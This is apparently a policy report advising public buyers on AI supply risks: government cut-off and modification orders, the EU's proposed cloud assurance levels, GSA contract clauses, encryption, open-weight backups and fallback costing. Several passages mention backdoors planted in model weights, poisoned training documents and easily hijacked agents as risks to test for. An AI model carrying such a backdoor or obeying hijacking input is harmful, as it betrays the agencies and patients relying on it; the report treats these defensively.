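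It is unclear how far these laws apply to AI. Both define communications services broadly, so a company that hosts a chatbot may well be covered. An order to retrain a model to give bad advice would be much harder to justify, because the British and Australian powers exist to help investigators obtain information. Leaks are therefore a more realistic fear than planted errors. Because of the secrecy rules, a buyer who has heard of no such notice for an AI model cannot conclude that none has been issued.

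The United States has no close equivalent to these notices. In 2016 the FBI used a 1789 law to obtain an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case when it found another way to unlock the phone, so higher courts never ruled on the order. Section 702 orders can also demand technical assistance, but their contents are secret.

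The American government has, however, pressed an AI developer to change its model. In February it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain an unrestricted Claude, but it never carried out the threat. It got a change by other means in June, when Anthropic worked with officials on the new classifier for Fable while both of the company's newest models were under export controls.

That classifier now checks the requests of Fable users everywhere, and Anthropic admits that it blocks more harmless coding and debugging work than before. Software teams in allied countries therefore got a somewhat less useful model because of a negotiation their governments had no part in. Anthropic announced the change and explained its purpose, so this was not sabotage. But it means that a government without a clear power to order a modification may be able to get one by threatening a cut-off.

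### The reply that such orders are rare and lawful

Officials and suppliers can fairly say that most allied customers will never receive one of these orders. This argument is most convincing for criminal warrants, where a judge examines the evidence and the published numbers are low. A company that refuses an American model only because of the CLOUD Act may give up a better product to avoid a very small risk.

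The rarity of such orders is less reassuring when a single order affects everyone who uses the model. Suppose the chance that an order interrupts a particular model is 2% each year, an invented figure. Over a five-year contract, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A ministry that uses the model to draft speeches can tolerate that risk, but a hospital that cannot admit patients without the model needs a fallback, even if it thinks the true figure is lower.

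Legality also matters because an official who has to cite a statute leaves a record that courts and journalists can examine, and both Apple and Legion had somewhere to bring a challenge. But the order is lawful under the issuing country's law, which gives foreign customers few protections. European data protection law may even forbid a disclosure that American law requires. In June, the government acted on a novel reading of its powers, and customers lost access before anyone could test that reading.

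An ally can also cause harm with these powers without wishing to misuse them. Commerce probably did not set out to harm British hospitals or European security agencies, but its order covered all foreigners and so harmed some allied users. When estimating the risk of a cut-off, a buyer should consider how governments behave in a hurry as well as whether they are friendly.

### Whether only Washington can fix the problem

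Chavez argues that contracts and European ownership cannot solve the problem, because the powers belong to the American government and only it can agree to limit them. He is right about contracts, because a sanctions order overrides them. A European provider may also depend on American chips, software or models, so European ownership may not remove the risk of being cut off.

He proposes that Washington should cut off a trusted ally only for listed reasons, such as sanctions evasion, theft of model weights or a serious security breach. In ordinary cases, the ally would first get notice and a chance to correct the problem. The government would have to name the law it was using, which would prevent confusion like that over Khan's email. Washington could act faster in an emergency, but essential public services would keep running even during a full cut-off.

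One of his rules, plainly a response to June, is that if the government is concerned about a model's ability rather than a particular customer, it should choose the narrowest restriction that works and justify its breadth. For instance, officials could have limited certain cyber-security uses of Fable while letting a school in Toronto keep using it to plan lessons. It is uncertain whether Anthropic could have separated those uses within hours, so such a rule would also require suppliers to build the controls in advance.

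For criminal investigations, Chavez wants prosecutors to approach a foreign public body or critical infrastructure operator, directly or through its government, before they approach the provider. He accepts that intelligence agencies cannot give such notice, so for them he wants Congress to turn the safeguards of Executive Order 14086 into law, which a new president could not remove without Congress. He would first write the promises into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which backs foreign sales of American AI, and later into statute.

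This kind of restraint has precedents. In 2006 the New York Times revealed that the US Treasury was examining European payment messages held by the financial network SWIFT, and allied governments then obtained European oversight of the Treasury's requests. The United States also stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 and later decided to build new satellites without the ability to do so. The satellite decision is the stronger precedent because hardware in orbit takes longer to change than a president's policy.

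The SWIFT case also shows the weakness in relying on Washington, since the limits came after a newspaper exposed the programme and allies objected. A small country has little power to obtain similar terms on its own. After the June order, some G7 members discussed a channel for trusted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, but they also recommend measures that states can take themselves, such as running models on local computers and keeping open-weight alternatives.

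Chavez's plan also leaves a sabotage risk because it covers cut-offs and access to data, but not secret orders to change a product. Britain and Australia have clearer powers to issue such orders than the United States does, so an American promise would not be enough. Britain and Australia would have to promise allied customers that they will not use those powers to alter systems that another government relies on.

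## Choosing an assurance level: the European Union's proposed rules for public buyers

The limits that Chavez wants Washington to accept do not exist yet, and European ministries have to buy AI systems in the meantime. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It would require public bodies in the EU to buy cloud services that meet one of four assurance levels, which grade a service's independence from non-EU control.

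The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) justifies its proposed rules for public buyers with figures on Europe's dependence on non-EU cloud providers. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The preamble lists sabotage, remote control, espionage and embargoes among the dangers of this dependence.

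The Act builds on two earlier schemes. France's cyber-security agency certifies cloud services under SecNumCloud, which since 2022 has limited non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. The Commission's 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework, written for its own purchases, grades bidders on eight objectives, including their supply chain and their exposure to foreign law.

### What each level requires

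The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives the criteria for each assurance level. A service at a higher level must also meet every criterion of the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof** | Provider's own assessment | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |
| **Location** | Provider, infrastructure and assets in the EU | Subcontractors and staff too | As level 2 | As level 2 |
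| **Customer data** | Stays in the EU unless the buyer explicitly requires otherwise | Also never trains AI that a non-EU company or state operates | As level 2 | Sensitive data stays in the EU without exception |
| **Staff** | No nationality rule | EU citizens available if the buyer needs them | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| **Technical support** | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from inside the EU | Only from EU residents and companies free of foreign control | As level 3 |
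| **Foreign control of the provider** | Permitted | Permitted if the provider can show that it cannot lead to data access, disruption or foreign sanctions | Barred, except for recognised partner countries | Barred |
| **Cyber-security** | State-of-the-art standards | EU certificate, grade "substantial" | As level 2 | EU certificate, grade "high" |
| **Non-EU software** | No general rule | Full component list, blocks on remote tampering, source-code audits of security-relevant parts, and a replacement plan | As level 2 | No foreign party may control a component's design, development or maintenance |

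The EU certificate for cloud services does not exist yet, so national certificates would count until it does.

At every level, a foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This mainly affects Chinese companies, because China has required such reports since 2021.

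Under the Act, auditors would trace a company's shareholders up to the ultimate owners, then check who can appoint directors, who can veto strategic decisions, and whether loans or commercial contracts give anyone influence. The Act has no fixed ownership cap like SecNumCloud's. An American fund with 20% of a Paris company could be within that cap but still count as controlling the company under the Act if it can block major decisions.

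### Who certifies a service

For level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. It sends the statement and its evidence to the national authority in the country where it has its main establishment, and the authority decides whether to recognise the service. Small and medium-sized providers skip this step, and their statements are recognised automatically in every member state, so a small company could qualify without any official reading its evidence.

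A provider that wants level 2, 3 or 4 must hire an independent auditor. The auditor must not have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is positive, the national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and authorities in other member states then have 60 days to object. The Commission settles disputes that the authorities refer to it. Recognised services go on a public list, and an auditor reviews each one every year.

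The provider chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The review by other countries' authorities is a useful check because they receive the evidence as well as the auditor's conclusion. Buyers would also be able to claim compensation for losses caused by a provider's breach of its obligations under the scheme, but they would have to discover the breach and prove it.

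### How a member state chooses the level

Article 29 would require each member state to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the Act's entry into force, and then every two years, or sooner if necessary. EU institutions would have to do the same. Each state would first list the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order. These can be in defence, policing, justice and border control, or in the critical sectors listed in an existing EU cyber-security directive, which include health and energy. The state would then assign each activity an assurance level of 2, 3 or 4.

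In the assessment, member states must consider how sensitive the data are, what would happen if a foreign state gained unlawful access to them or if the service stopped, and whether to use several suppliers. They send the results to the Commission within three months, and the Commission can impose a different level if it finds the chosen one inadequate. If an activity needs a different service, the public body has at most 12 months to switch.

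The list of required factors omits false or harmful output. Suppose a model sorts calls to an ambulance service by urgency. Its data may be less sensitive than a hospital's patient records, and staff could take over if it stopped, but a planted fault that gave certain calls the wrong priority could kill people. The list is a minimum, so a member state can add this risk, and should for any system whose answers people act on.

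Public bodies whose activities are not on the state's list need only level 1. Any public body can buy outside the levels if no suitable recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Private companies in critical sectors may carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could make them compulsory in specific circumstances.

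### Whether the levels cover a hosted model

Wilson Sonsini tells clients in *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) that the definition of a cloud service includes remotely hosted AI systems. This is correct for the service, but recital 10 of the proposal excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". The assurance levels therefore apply to the company that hosts a model, its staff, its data centre and how it delivers answers, but not to the model's weights.

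The levels do not apply to self-hosting on the buyer's own computers, because the buyer is not using a cloud service. If the buyer runs the weights on rented machines, the levels cover the rental.

Auditors can still ask for a description of a model, including its version and training sources, to check that customer data is not used to train foreign AI. But they would use it to trace the customer's data, not to look for a planted fault, so even a level 4 certificate does not replace a backdoor scan.

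The Act's other rules on buying AI are mostly industrial policy. Public bodies buying innovative AI systems would have to give some credit for European technology, research or hardware. This credit must not decide the contract, and the European Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. A bidder with no European content would still beat a European one that received all 15 if it led by more than 15 points on the other criteria. Member states would also aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. None of these rules requires anyone to test a model for sabotage.

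### An American model in Frankfurt

Suppose an American developer's German subsidiary runs the company's model in a Frankfurt data centre and offers it to Germany's health ministry. The ministry would use the model over a network, so the levels apply to the service. The level required depends on the work. Germany might accept level 1 for summarising published research, but require level 2 for planning hospital capacity and level 3 for searching a national database of patient records.

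The service could probably reach level 1 because the subsidiary is established in the EU and the servers and data are in Frankfurt. The subsidiary would still need independent evidence that American law does not force it to report software flaws early.

Under Level 2, the company's engineers in California could not run the Frankfurt service or answer the ministry's support requests, and the company could not send prompts to the United States to investigate misuse. According to William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, an American provider may have to separate its European operations to a significant degree.

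The hardest criterion at level 2 is point 2.1(g) of the annex. The subsidiary must show that neither its parent nor the American government can read the ministry's data, disrupt the service or make the subsidiary apply American sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. Encryption protects prompts less well than stored files, because the model normally has to process the prompt in readable form. The subsidiary would need to block the parent's access to the machines while they are running, perhaps with hardware that shields data during processing.

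An order like the one in June would be a further problem, because if Commerce barred foreigners from the model, the subsidiary would have to stop serving the ministry or risk penalties under American law. Technical separation can keep the parent from switching off the Frankfurt machines, but it does not release the subsidiary from the order. Level 2 is the highest level the service could reach, but an auditor could reasonably refuse it on that ground, so the ministry should not count on it.

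A service whose provider is controlled by an American parent company cannot qualify for Level 3, because point 3.1(g) bars providers controlled by a company outside the EU. William Fry attributes this exclusion to the CLOUD Act, but the parent's control would disqualify the service even if Congress repealed that law.

The result changes if a French-owned cloud company hosts the same model. The American developer does not seem to count as a subcontractor at level 3 if it only delivers the weights and never needs access to sensitive information. The French company could then qualify, because the levels do not cover the model. The ministry would be better protected against a warrant or a shutdown by the host, but the developer could still have planted a backdoor before delivery. American export controls can also apply to the technology itself, whoever owns the host.

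Level 4 would be harder to meet, even for the French company. The annex covers software but not hardware, so American processors are acceptable. But Nvidia, the American company whose processors run many of the largest models, also writes the drivers and tools those processors need. Read literally, the rule against foreign control of software components would exclude a service that depends on that software.

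### How suppliers from partner countries may qualify

Article 18 would let the Commission open level 3 to providers from what it calls associated countries. (The annex cites Article 19 for this, apparently by mistake.) An associated country must meet all of the following conditions:

- The EU has formally recognised its data protection as adequate.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on government access to non-personal data.
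- It cannot compel the provider to degrade or disrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
- It does not impede the supply of the provider's most advanced technology.
- It keeps its cloud market open to EU companies and gives them equivalent access to public contracts.

The provider itself must then meet the level 2 conditions on foreign control and the other level 3 criteria, including the rule that staff be EU citizens. It should also allow reasonable access to its code. Level 4 has no such exception, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

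The United States would fail under current law because its sanctions and export controls can force a company to stop serving a customer. A presidential promise of restraint would probably not be enough, since the powers would remain in law. Congress might solve the problem by passing a statute that protects allied customers and clearly limits those powers.

Even close partners could have difficulty meeting the condition. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but this does not mean it will recognise them. Under a strict reading, British orders to remove encryption could count as degrading the service. The Commission will have to interpret the condition generously or leave some of them out.

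Recognition can also end. If a partner country adopts a law that breaks the conditions, the Commission must suspend, amend or withdraw its decision. The supplier could then lose level 3 even if it has done nothing wrong.

### The dispute over ownership

American cloud companies have responded to European worries by offering "sovereign" versions of their services. The European Commission argues that these still leave the supplier exposed to foreign law and forced disruption, because a supplier under foreign law has to obey foreign orders whatever its contract says. It adds that earlier enforcement of EU data protection law led to stronger contracts but little change in Europe's dependence.

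This argument is sound for cut-off and disclosure orders, as Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate illustrates. But it is hard to reconcile with level 2, which accepts foreign-controlled providers if they take suitable measures. If a subsidiary is legally bound to obey an order, no internal measure fully solves the problem. The Commission should explain what evidence would satisfy an auditor, or level 2 may certify the offers that the proposal's preamble criticises.

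Critics respond that a service with a new owner would still rely on American chips, models and updates. The proposal excludes hardware and models, which partly supports their point. At level 2 and above, the rules against remote tampering reduce the danger from software updates, but they do not apply to new versions of the model.

EU ownership removes one company that a foreign government could order to cut off the service or copy the data. This helps even if the developer and the chip maker remain American, though the critics are right that EU ownership does not make a system independent.

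How much an EU-owned service is worth to a ministry depends on the use. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs €600,000 a year more than an American service that has a 2% yearly chance of a forced interruption. If an interruption would cost the ministry €20 million, the expected loss is €400,000 a year, and the extra price is too high on this ground alone. If an interruption would cost €100 million, the expected loss is €2 million a year, and the European service is worth the extra price if it removes at least 30% of the risk.

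CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* argues that the rules should strengthen security without weakening innovation, competition or global integration. The concern about competition is reasonable, because one of the Act's stated objectives is to raise European providers' market share by 2035. A law concerned only with security would not need that target. The Commission relies on the public-order exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, but a trade partner could cite the target as evidence of protectionism.

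But the Act would close only part of the market to American companies. They could compete for level 1 contracts and perhaps for level 2, which William Fry expects to cover about a fifth of public-sector work. The Commission's working assumption for level 4 is about 1%, according to the Mondaq version of the article. These are forecasts, and member states' own assessments could produce very different shares.

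### Where the proposal stands

The Act was still a proposal in December 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve the same text, and either can seek changes to the levels. The Council had called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in December 2025, before the Commission proposed its scheme, but that did not commit governments to barring foreign-controlled providers at level 3. Fear of American retaliation could also weaken the proposal, as fear of Chinese retaliation reportedly weakened the Cybersecurity Act revision.

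If the EU published the final law on 1 January 2028, for example, it would enter into force that month and apply from January 2029, when the first risk assessments would also be due. A ministry with an unsuitable service might then have until about January 2030 to move. The criteria could change again after that, since the Commission would review them at least every 18 months. It could amend them without a new act of Parliament and Council, although either could block an amendment. A ministry that signs a five-year contract in 2027 should therefore plan for a possible change of host before the contract ends.

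## Writing the contract, hosting the model and keeping a second supplier

A ministry that may have to change hosts mid-contract has to prepare for the move before it signs, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards. It can negotiate terms with the supplier, choose where the model runs and decide what takes over if the model fails. Each measure helps against only some harms.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves |
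|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes, fixed versions, rollback | Faults that arrive in an update | Faults in the version the buyer first approved; cut-off orders |
| Audit rights and incident reports | Delay between a break-in and the buyer's response | Incidents that the supplier misses, hides or may not legally reveal |
| Exit terms | Time and cost of leaving a supplier | The outage before a replacement works |
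| Customer-held keys | Disclosure of stored files | Disclosure of prompts while the model reads them; planted faults |
| Confidential computing | Snooping by the host; secret changes to approved software | Faults in the approved software or model; cut-off orders |
| Cloud run by a local company | Foreign orders to the host | Planted faults; orders that stop updates or cover the model itself |
| Self-hosted weights | Withdrawal of the copy in hand; disclosure by the supplier | Faults planted before delivery; loss of new versions |
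| Second supplier and tested fallback | Length and cost of an outage | Stolen data; events that stop both systems |

### What a contract can do

The United States General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has written a contract clause for language models that other buyers can borrow from. It took effect on 19 October 2026, after suppliers criticised two drafts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it is policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking.

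The clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it drops out of the contract if the contractor uses a model only for internal work. A buyer worried about sabotage has reason to be wary of copying that exception, because internal work can still affect what the government receives. If a contractor's programmers write a tax system with a backdoored coding assistant, the government receives the insecure code even though it never uses the assistant.

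Under the clause, a contractor must give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing one model with another. When a developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days from the developer's notice to tell the government, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Thirty days may be enough for a buyer to rerun its acceptance tests, but only if it can already use the new model. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, handled this better. It would have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. A buyer should ask for that overlap and for the right to return to the old version if the new one causes problems.

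Rollback would have helped a customer who installed the malicious release of Amazon Q, but it doesn't help if the version the buyer first approved contains a backdoor. With a hosted model, the buyer also has to trust the host not to change the version, unless the host offers remote attestation. The contract should therefore let the buyer run its own tests at any time. The GSA clause reserves this right for the government, and the first draft also let the government keep its test questions secret. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the second draft let contractors withhold their source code and weights. A buyer who wants to scan a closed model's weights for backdoors therefore has to negotiate that separately.

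If a security incident may affect government data, the contractor must report it within 72 hours of discovery, send daily updates until the incident is over and keep the evidence for 90 days. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in internally by 12 August, so a customer with such a term could have expected a warning by 15 August instead of 10 September. But the deadline runs only from the supplier's discovery, and a supplier that planted the fault itself will not report it.

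MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports a term on compelled modification that requires contractors to disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A ministry outside the United States can ask the same question about changes made for the US government. Anthropic, for example, could have answered truthfully about the classifier it added to Fable in June. A supplier under a secret British or Australian notice could not answer truthfully, which makes a "no" less reliable from a company subject to those countries' laws.

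In the first draft, the GSA also tried to settle the question that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies, but it said suppliers did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. It would therefore have overridden a usage policy, but probably not a refusal trained into the model, which was what worried the D.C. Circuit. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring, and *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* reports that it also removed the ban on refusals.

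A ministry that needs a model for a sensitive task is better off naming that task in the contract and testing the model on it before acceptance. A general right to use the model for any lawful purpose doesn't ensure that the model will perform that task.

When the contract ends, the GSA clause requires contractors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats. They must then permanently delete that data and any custom work, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise in writing. Deletion limits what a later warrant or intruder could obtain, but an agency that has paid to fine-tune an open model should copy the weights first, because that copy may be its best fallback.

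The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, but decommissioning it may still be expensive. FedScoop reports that after a termination for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order's value. On a $2 million order, the agency could recover at most $500,000 of those costs, even if it had built the model into dozens of other systems.

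The GSA clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms, but no contract can override a sanctions order or an export control. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that existing supplier-risk frameworks had not addressed a withdrawal that the law requires and the supplier cannot fix. A buyer can still negotiate for immediate notice where the law allows it, a refund for the lost period, help moving to another model, and the right to keep running any copy it holds, as far as the law permits. Many contracts excuse a supplier from its obligations when a government intervenes, so the contract needs separate wording to keep these duties in force.

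### Keys and confidential computing

Encryption can limit what a supplier can hand over. With customer-held keys, the buyer encrypts its stored files and keeps the key on its own hardware, so a cloud company that receives a warrant can surrender only scrambled files. Buyers should check whether the service description asks for a copy of the key, because some providers ask customers to upload one to the provider's own key store, where a court order can reach it.

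The host's machine still has to decrypt each prompt before the model can process it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the part of its memory that the model uses, so the host's administrators see only scrambled data even while the model is running.

The buyer can use remote attestation to link this protection to its decryption keys. The buyer's key server checks the machine's signed hash against a list of approved versions and releases the key only if it finds a match. If a government ordered the host to load a version that copied prompts, the hash would change and the key server would not release the key.

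The key server refuses only software that isn't on the buyer's approved list, so it will release the key as usual if the buyer approves the altered version as an ordinary update, or if the approved software already contains a way to leak data. The buyer also has to trust the chip maker, usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which are all American. Academic researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected memory. A backdoor in the weights works just as well in encrypted memory, and the supplier can still switch the service off.

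A buyer that holds its own encryption key will lose its data if it loses the key. It needs a second copy of the key in another building and staff who have practised restoring files with it.

### What a "sovereign cloud" buys

Cloud companies use the word "sovereign" for different arrangements. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own German company and data centres, with staff in the EU, but Amazon still owns it. In France, S3NS, controlled by the defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. An American court has much less power over Thales than over Google, though Washington could still stop Google from supplying updates. Some suppliers also sell a disconnected version, which the buyer or a local contractor runs on a site with no outside network connection.

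The EU's proposed assurance levels would sort such offers largely by who controls the host. A buyer also needs to know how long the service would keep running if the foreign supplier stopped all support tomorrow, and should ask to see the test behind the answer. Software that must renew its licence online every week may stop within days. A disconnected system may run for months, but without security fixes.

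A sovereign cloud doesn't guarantee access to any particular model. In June, companies that used Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost them at the same time as its direct customers. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this happened because the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier. A French-run cloud that passed prompts on to Anthropic would have lost Fable too. If the cloud had already held the weights, nobody could have switched the model off remotely, but continuing to use it might have broken American export rules.

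### Open weights as a hedge

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights suit governments better than a closed service because a vendor cannot take back a file that the government holds. This is true of a copy the government already has.

Grogan's claim that open models have reached the performance of the best closed ones is too strong. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the strongest closed models completed the simulated network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi in one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap in cyber tasks is narrowing but still material. The gap may hardly matter for sorting letters or searching case files. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. On that trend, the computing needed would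 fall to an eighth in two years, so an open model that can do a fixed task today should soon have cheaper successors.

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, with Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM, though Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released open weights. A European ministry that wants a backup in case of an American cut-off may therefore end up with a model trained in China. Hosting the model itself removes the risk that the developer will withdraw it or read the ministry's prompts, but any fault planted during training will still be in the weights.

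Whether that is a good trade depends on the work. A Chinese model may be an acceptable backup for three weeks of summarising documents, if it runs on machines with no outside connection and staff check the results. It would be a poor choice for an agent that reads outside email and can change records, because CAISI found agents built on DeepSeek's models easy to hijack.

The GSA clause does not require contractors to pass on its foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose makers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. This exemption does not cover models with only open weights. The distinction is sensible, because published training data lets an inspector look for poisoned documents. Still, a few hundred such documents are easy to miss in a very large collection, and the developer may not have published everything it used.

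Running a large open model also takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Holding them takes 20 of Nvidia's H200 processors, at 141 gigabytes per processor, and answering questions takes more memory. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, only as an order of magnitude, that national facilities running open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A single ministry can spend far less if a smaller model meets its needs.

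The hedge covers only models that the buyer has already downloaded and can run. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted companies to lobby on both sides. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked Washington to preserve American developers' access to foreign open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement in favour of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. China could also stop its companies from releasing their next models.

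Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with machines that can run them, instead of relying on a download site. A stored model goes out of date, so the buyer should test newer models at least once a year and replace its copy when a better one passes.

### When both suppliers fail together

A ministry that backs up Claude with a hosted OpenAI model is covered if either company has a technical failure, but the US Commerce Department could withdraw both models on the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. They add that an executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release.

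Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of a cut-off in any year. If the risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from government orders that would cover both companies, the chance is at least 2.5%, ten times as high.

A comparable supplier under a different government is hard to find. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite come from those two countries. But a backup does not have to match the main system. An allied buyer could use a smaller European model, a self-hosted open one, a conventional program or its own staff, as long as the backup can handle the most urgent work.

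Two products can also share a weakness unrelated to governments. They may run on the same underlying model, in the same data centre or behind the same integrator's login system. The buyer can find such overlaps by listing the parties behind each product and comparing the lists.

Many firms may also depend on one vendor. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulated this with 60 fictional AI vendors and 220 fictional banks. The largest vendor served 194 banks. When an attacker compromised one of the most important vendors, an average of 128 banks were in difficulty at the worst point. Compromising two of the top five at once raised the average to 187. An attack on ten small vendors affected only about 27.

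Leytes warns against reading any of these numbers as a forecast for a real institution. The model also assumes that a break-in can spread from one vendor to any other that serves the same bank, and an attack that starts at a top vendor infects 43 of the 60 vendors on average. This probably exaggerates the spread, because sharing a customer rarely gives an intruder a way from one AI company into another. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The contrast between large and small vendors is more reliable than any single figure, because a vendor with 194 customers can harm more banks than one with five under almost any assumptions.

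A bank cannot change how many of its competitors use the same vendor, but it can plan for that vendor's failure. Its competitors will all look for a replacement on the same day, and the remaining suppliers may not have enough processors for everyone. A buyer that relies on a second hosted model should therefore pay for reserved capacity, because an ordinary account with no guaranteed volume may be useless when the first vendor fails.

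### Building a fallback that works

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recommends that a military customer treat every model as a replaceable part. The customer's own software would choose which model gets each task, convert all answers into a common format, apply the customer's rules, keep the logs and leave the final decision to an authorised person. It would also have a reduced mode for when no suitable model is available. Wei and Shu ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

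They make a conceptual argument without an experiment, and they promote a design whose inner workings they keep secret. But an agency can apply the advice without their product. Programmers may need weeks to connect another model if the agency's records system sends requests straight to one company's interface, but only hours if all requests pass through a program that the agency controls. That program needs at least as much protection as the model, because a saboteur who controls it controls every answer.

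An agency can only find out whether its fallback works by using it. In a good drill, the agency switches real work to the backup for a day without warning most of the staff, and records how long the switch took, which tasks failed and how many errors reviewers found. Instructions written for one model often produce worse answers from another. Drills reveal this, along with more ordinary problems such as an expired password or a backup that depends on a database in the same cloud as the main system.

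### Whether the fallback is worth its cost

Suppose an agency loses €400,000 for every day without its model and estimates a 5% chance each year of an 18-day cut-off, about as long as Fable's in June. That cut-off would cost €7.2 million, so the expected loss is €360,000 a year.

With a fallback, the agency has a full outage for two days while it switches over. For the next sixteen days it still loses a quarter as much per day, because the backup is slower and less accurate. The cut-off now costs 2 × €400,000 + 16 × €100,000 = €2.4 million, and the expected loss falls by €240,000 to €120,000 a year. The fallback is worth having if keeping it ready costs less than €240,000 a year.

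The fallback saves €4.8 million each time it is needed. If keeping it on standby costs €300,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 6.25% (€300,000 divided by €4.8 million).

| Change to the example | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| No change | €240,000 |
| The yearly chance of a cut-off is 1% | €48,000 |
| The yearly chance of a cut-off is 10% | €480,000 |
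| Switching over takes five days, not two | €195,000 |
| Half of all cut-offs also stop the fallback | €120,000 |

The last row shows that the fallback is worth half as much if one order has an even chance of stopping both models. In that case, an agency may do better with a weaker model that the order cannot reach. The row on switching time shows that drills are worth €45,000 a year if they cut the switch from five days to two. The example leaves out ordinary technical outages, which are shorter than a government cut-off but much more common, so the real saving is probably higher.

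Expected cost is a reasonable guide for an agency that can absorb a bad year, but a poor one for a hospital. With a 5% chance each year of a cut-off that costs €7.2 million, the expected cost is €360,000 a year, but in any given year the hospital loses either nothing or the full €7.2 million. The probability of at least one cut-off in ten years is about 40%. The calculation also leaves out the deaths of any patients who may die as a result. The harm falls partly on patients, who had no say in whether the hospital paid for a backup.

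A government is more likely to restrict a model during an international crisis, when an allied army also needs it most, so the chance of a cut-off and the daily loss rise together. An adversary who learns of the outage can exploit it. A dependent state may also make concessions in a negotiation because it fears a cut-off, and the calculation leaves out that loss if the cut-off never happens.

For these uses, the buyer should first decide how long it can safely do without the system and then look for the cheapest arrangement that meets that limit. If an emergency department can manage for only 30 minutes without its triage software, a fallback that takes two days to start is no use, even if its expected cost is low.

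### What the decision record should contain

Somebody will eventually have to judge whether the buyer chose well, perhaps an auditor after a routine purchase or an inquiry after a disaster. That person should find a dated record, written before the contract was signed, with the following entries:

- **Use.** What the system does, who acts on its answers, and the worst result of a wrong answer, a leak and an outage.
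- **Parties.** The developer, host, integrator and other suppliers by name, with the exact model version and the evidence for each claim that a party cannot alter, withdraw or read something.
- **Tests.** Which tests the buyer ran on which file or service, what they found, and which kinds of backdoor they could have missed.
- **Starting estimate.** How likely the buyer thought sabotage was before testing, and the facts about the supplier behind that figure.
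- **Legal powers.** Which governments could order a cut-off, a disclosure or a modification, and whether the supplier could tell the buyer.
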